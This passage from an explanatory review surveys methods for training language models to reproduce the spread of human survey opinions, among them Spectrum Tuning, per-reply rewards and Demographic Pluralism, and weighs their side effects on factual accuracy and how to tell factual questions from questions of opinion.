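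It also helped on questions and populations absent from training. On this test, which used World Values Survey data, Qwen3-32B had these distances:

| Method | New questions | New populations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.088 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| First stage only | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| Both stages | 0.051 | 0.062 | 0.069 |

Most of the gain comes from ordinary training on shares, and the second stage adds least when everything is new. The second stage assumes that each trait has the same effect regardless of a person's other traits. If living in a rural area makes older people oppose car-free streets but doesn't change younger people's views, the pooled shift will be wrong for both groups. Pollsters already use regression models to pool information across small groups, so a language model should outperform those models as well as the raw sample.

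*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (November 2026) builds the same idea into the model's structure. It starts from the national result for a question and trains a model only on how each group departs from that result. If the model has learned nothing about a group, it returns the national shares, which is a sensible fallback. The drawback is that the method needs an existing national result for each question.

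### Spectrum Tuning

A model trained only on opinion polls learns about one kind of variation. Spectrum Tuning, a training method that Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Some tasks consist of people's opinions and ratings. Others consist of draws from a known random process or interchangeable texts, such as poems in a given form.

Each training example has a description of the task followed by several outputs in random order. An output may come with an input, such as the survey question that a person was answering. The loss counts only the outputs:

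$$L = -\sum_j \ln P_M(y_j \mid z, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, x_j)$$

where $z$ is the description, $x_j$ an input and $y_j$ an output. When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description and any input to go on, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it can narrow that spread using the examples it has already seen. In about a fifth of cases the software drops the description, and the model has to learn from the examples alone.

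Sorensen and colleagues tested three models on seven datasets held out of training. Spectrum Tuning matched the target distributions better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen–Shannon divergence of Google's Gemma 3 was 0.094 for the base model, 0.270 after Google's own post-training and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. So the method improves a little on a base model and a lot on a normal chat model. It also raised the share of probability on valid answers from about half in the base models to over 90%.

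Training on Spectrum Tuning data gave a lower average divergence (0.086) than training on an equal amount of data in the same format from tasks that test knowledge and ability (0.111). But the Spectrum-tuned models were worse assistants than normal chat models. They often ignored requests such as "in five words", and they did about as well as base models on standard tests of ability.

### Rewarding the right mix of answers

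Reinforcement learning normally makes a model's answers less varied, because it rewards one reply at a time. Rewarding a whole group of replies for having the right mix doesn't work in the usual setup. Training there strengthens only the replies that score above their group's average, and none do if every reply gets the same reward.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, solve this by giving each reply its own reward:

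$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $q(x_i)$ is the target share of the answer in reply $i$, and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other replies that gave the same answer. Suppose a model writes 64 replies about car-free streets, and the target is for 50% to recommend broad expansion and 20% to favor no change. If 44 of the other 63 replies recommend broad expansion, a reply that also recommends it gets a reward of −0.40. A reply that favors no change gets +0.21 if six of the other 63 do too. On average, these rewards move the model toward the target.

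Before training, the very small model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave heads a probability of 67.8% when asked to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. Training on coins and other random processes lowered this to 4.1%. In a separate run on survey questions and draws from an urn, training removed 80 to 92% of the part of the model's error that exceeded what chance would produce. On a task about book preferences that was not in the training data, it removed 61 to 72% of that excess error.

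The prompts in these tests stated the target shares, so the training mostly teaches a model to sample from figures it is given, which is useful when a real survey exists. When Arabi and colleagues left out the figures and the model had to infer them, for example from the respondent's country, the training still reduced the error by 56 to 69%.

### Averaging over simulated people

Other methods need no survey results on the question at hand. In Modular Pluralism, proposed by Feng and colleagues in 2024, several models each learn from the writing of a different community, and the method averages their answers. It was an early attempt to get a spread of opinion from models that tend to give one answer, but it relies on each model accurately representing its community. In Suh and colleagues' tests, it reduced errors in identifying the most common answer from 72.7% to 55.6%. However, its Wasserstein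 distance was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 that giving every answer an equal share would have scored.

*Demographic Pluralism*, from September 2026, goes below the level of communities and uses no extra training. For each question and country, the method has these steps:

1. A language model chooses which traits matter for the question. Age and gender are always included, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional.
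2. Software combines the traits into groups and estimates each group's size from public statistics. If 10% of a country's people are women over 60 and 30% are Catholic, it puts Catholic women over 60 at 3%, which ignores any link between age and religion.
3. A model removes implausible groups, then writes several different viewpoints for each remaining one.
4. A model answers the survey question from each viewpoint. The software averages the answers within each group and then across groups.

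The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance from survey answers on 1,191 questions in up to 131 countries. "Training on shares" is a method by Cao and colleagues (2025), similar to Suh and colleagues', in which the model was trained on 730 other questions.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the country in the prompt | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
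| Modular Pluralism | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Training on shares | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Training on shares produced both the best and the worst result. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way gave less accurate results than just naming the country, so Suh and colleagues' success with American polls may not carry over to another model and a more varied set of countries. Demographic Pluralism was more dependable, but a distance of 0.27 is still large.

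The gains were largest on the 56.8% of question–country pairs where no answer had a share above 60%. The older methods put too much probability on one answer for these pairs.

Having several viewpoints per group was important. With only one, Qwen2.5-7B's distance rose from 0.211 to 0.314 for countries and from 0.267 to 0.381 for the groups within them, on the pairs where the researchers could check both. This fits the evidence that models stereotype people when given only a demographic label.

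Counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by size, even though a population's opinion is by definition the weighted average. This is probably because the method made bigger errors on the larger groups, so giving them less weight reduced the total error. This isn't a reason to ignore group sizes in general, because better estimates for the large groups would reverse the result.

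### Does the model become random on facts?

These training methods don't require a model to be unsure of facts. Each question has its own target, so a flexible enough model could learn to split its answers 50%, 30% and 20% on one question and always give the same answer on another. But the model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one kind of question can affect its answers to other kinds.

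Jo tested for this by training Llama 3.2 1B on two sets of human answers. The first was OpinionQA, and Jo used 70% of its questions for training. The average distance was 0.22 across all questions before training and 0.13 on the held-out test questions afterward. In another experiment with eight topics, training on almost any one topic improved the match on the others. The match improved most when the topics were related, such as when the model was trained on politics and tested on trust in institutions.

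The second set came from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people questions like "Besides books, name something people read." The most common answer was magazines, which 49 people gave. These answers aren't lettered options, so the model had to learn the probability of each word or part of a word in turn. The match improved less, with the total variation distance on new questions falling by 7 points to 0.67. The model still produced none of the respondents' answers on a fifth of those questions.

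Jo then gave both trained models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. After training on the survey, the model was less accurate and less certain in almost all of the 15 subjects Jo plotted, but after training on *Family Feud*, it was more accurate and more certain.

Both training sets teach a model to match how people's answers vary, so matching a population can't explain the survey-trained model's lower scores. Jo suspects that the survey training taught the model to spread its probability over the letters A to D, and that it did the same on a test that also uses letters. *Family Feud* answers may have helped because they contain everyday knowledge. When Jo asked the survey-trained model eight open questions, including the capital of France, its replies looked the same as before that training.

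The *Family Feud* model's open replies became shorter. About a third of its stories broke off early, and its jokes consistently stopped before the punchline. However, the joke setups were more varied than those of the original model, which had mainly told one type of joke.

The experiment is limited evidence because it tested only one very small model, and larger models may have more capacity to keep the two behaviors separate. The two datasets also differ in format, subject and size, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Jo also reports no overall change in MMLU scores. The results are better evidence that side effects are hard to predict than that survey training generally damages knowledge.

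Arabi and colleagues' experiments give firmer numbers, though again for one small model:

| Training | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random processes, cross-entropy loss | 58.4% | 48.2% |
| Random processes, reward for each reply | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| Opinion questions and urn draws, reward for each reply | 58.4% | 56.3% |

With the first kind of training, the model's score on a test of following instructions also fell, from 51.2% to 28.1%. The model's training answers were mostly numbers, so Jo's explanation about letters can't account for all such damage. The training method seems to matter as well as the target. The runs with rewards included a penalty for diverging from the original model, which probably helped preserve its existing knowledge.

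MMLU accuracy may also understate the problem, because it depends only on which answer is most probable. If training lowers a model's probability for the right answer from 90% to 60%, its accuracy doesn't change. But if the model samples its answers, it will now be wrong 40% of the time instead of 10%. A more direct test would ask a survey-trained model questions like what shape the Earth is, a thousand times each, and count the wrong answers.

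As a precaution, developers could mix factual questions into the training data, with 100% of the target distribution on the right answer to each. Suh and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. A company could load the added weights to simulate a survey and leave them out of its chatbot.

### Telling the questions apart

The same chatbot may get both kinds of question, so it needs a way to choose how to answer each. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, have a model sort each prompt into one of eight types and then tell it what may vary. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should always get the same answer. "How many divisors does 196 have?" should too, but the method can vary. A request for a riddle can get a new one each time, and a question asking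 for advice or opinions can get different views.

In a small study, 22 people judged whether 105 pairs of replies differed in a meaningful way. Judgments by models that used the eight types had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority judgment, compared with 0.78 for a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The types therefore capture differences that people care about. However, the correlations don't measure how often a model assigns a prompt to the right type.

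The types also group together questions that need different policies. "What is a good Mother's Day gift?" and a question about gun control both count as requests for advice or opinions. A model can suggest flowers to one person and books to another without harming either. But if it gave different users different views on gun control, it would hide the disagreement from each of them, which was the main objection to sampling.

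Software for checking news articles does something similar with sentences, and its error rates give a rough idea of the difficulty. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) uses a classifier from 2023 that separates subjective sentences from objective ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of cases it finds, was 0.87 in Turkish, 0.78 in English and 0.74 in German. If both kinds of error were equally common, a score of 0.78 would mean that 22% of the sentences it called subjective were not, and that it missed 22% of those that were. Current models may well do better, and results for news sentences may not carry over to questions.

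Even a perfect classifier of this kind would sort some questions the wrong way for a chatbot. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) tested language models on the same task, with instructions that treat factual information as objective even if it is controversial, and predictions as subjective. Under such rules, the question of who owns Loaita Cay would be objective, although a good answer has to name several claimants. The question of how a court will rule on a broken boiler would be subjective, although the tenant needs the odds rather than a range of opinions.

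The accuracy a classifier needs depends on what the model does with the result. Suppose the classifier mistakes one in ten factual questions for matters of opinion, and a fifth of the public is wrong or unsure about each of those questions. If a chatbot then samples its answers in proportion to public opinion, 2% of the people who ask factual questions will get a wrong or useless answer. If it reports the spread of opinion instead, those people will get a true reply that leaves out the evidence.

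### Waiting for an instruction

A model that samples only when asked doesn't have to guess when to sample. A researcher who writes "Answer as a randomly chosen American adult would" has asked for sampling, and everyone else gets the model's normal policy. The form of the request depends on the model. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) instructs post-trained models to play a survey participant and gives base models an interview transcript to continue.

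Telling a model to sample from a distribution doesn't give it the ability to do so. Models that can state a distribution correctly often fail to sample from it, as with the coin that should almost never land heads. Asking a model to answer as a typical person from a given country doesn't fix this either. In tests by Liu and colleagues, naming a country changed how often a model's estimate of the top answer matched its own answer by less than five percentage points, and for Qwen2.5-72B the two matched less often.

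Training and instructions can work together. Arabi and colleagues' training prompts all described a distribution and asked for one draw from it, which clearly signals when to be random. Spectrum-Tuned models use labeled descriptions, inputs and outputs instead of the usual chat format, which could serve as a similar signal. But Sorensen and colleagues suspect that giving the single best reply and matching a distribution may conflict so deeply that developers will need separate models and have to choose one for each use.

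### Several answers with probabilities

A model can also avoid the choice by putting its whole distribution in one reply. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason once and then list three different answers, each with its confidence that the answer is correct. The reward for $K$ answers $a_i$ with confidences $q_i$ is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \text{ correct}] \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(q_i - \mathbf{1}[a_i \text{ correct}]\right)^2$$

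where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The first part rewards finding correct answers, and the second penalizes badly judged confidence. In one example, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood. The model lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. If only tuberculosis were correct, the reward would be $1 - (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.82$.

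On a test of medical diagnosis, the model's lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate replies from a model trained to give one answer. The lists also used well under half as much text. However, the model's first choice was right only 43% of the time, instead of 55%.

The stated confidences were accurate on diagnosis but not on trivia questions from which Puri and colleagues had removed some of the supporting text. On those questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for the first answer was 31 percentage points, compared with 13 for the single-answer model. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the correct answer was among its three answers less than 30% of the time.

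The percentages in this training express how likely each answer is to be correct, and no answer about car-free streets is correct in that sense. The method would suit opinions with a small change, counting an answer as a success if a randomly drawn respondent gave it. Since the penalty is a Brier score, which is strictly proper, the model would learn to write the true share of people who give each answer. The first part of the reward would push it to list the most common answers, so a three-answer list would leave out those of smaller minorities.

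A model trained both ways would have two numbers for many answers, its own confidence and the share of the public that agrees, so any number in its replies would need a label showing which one it is.
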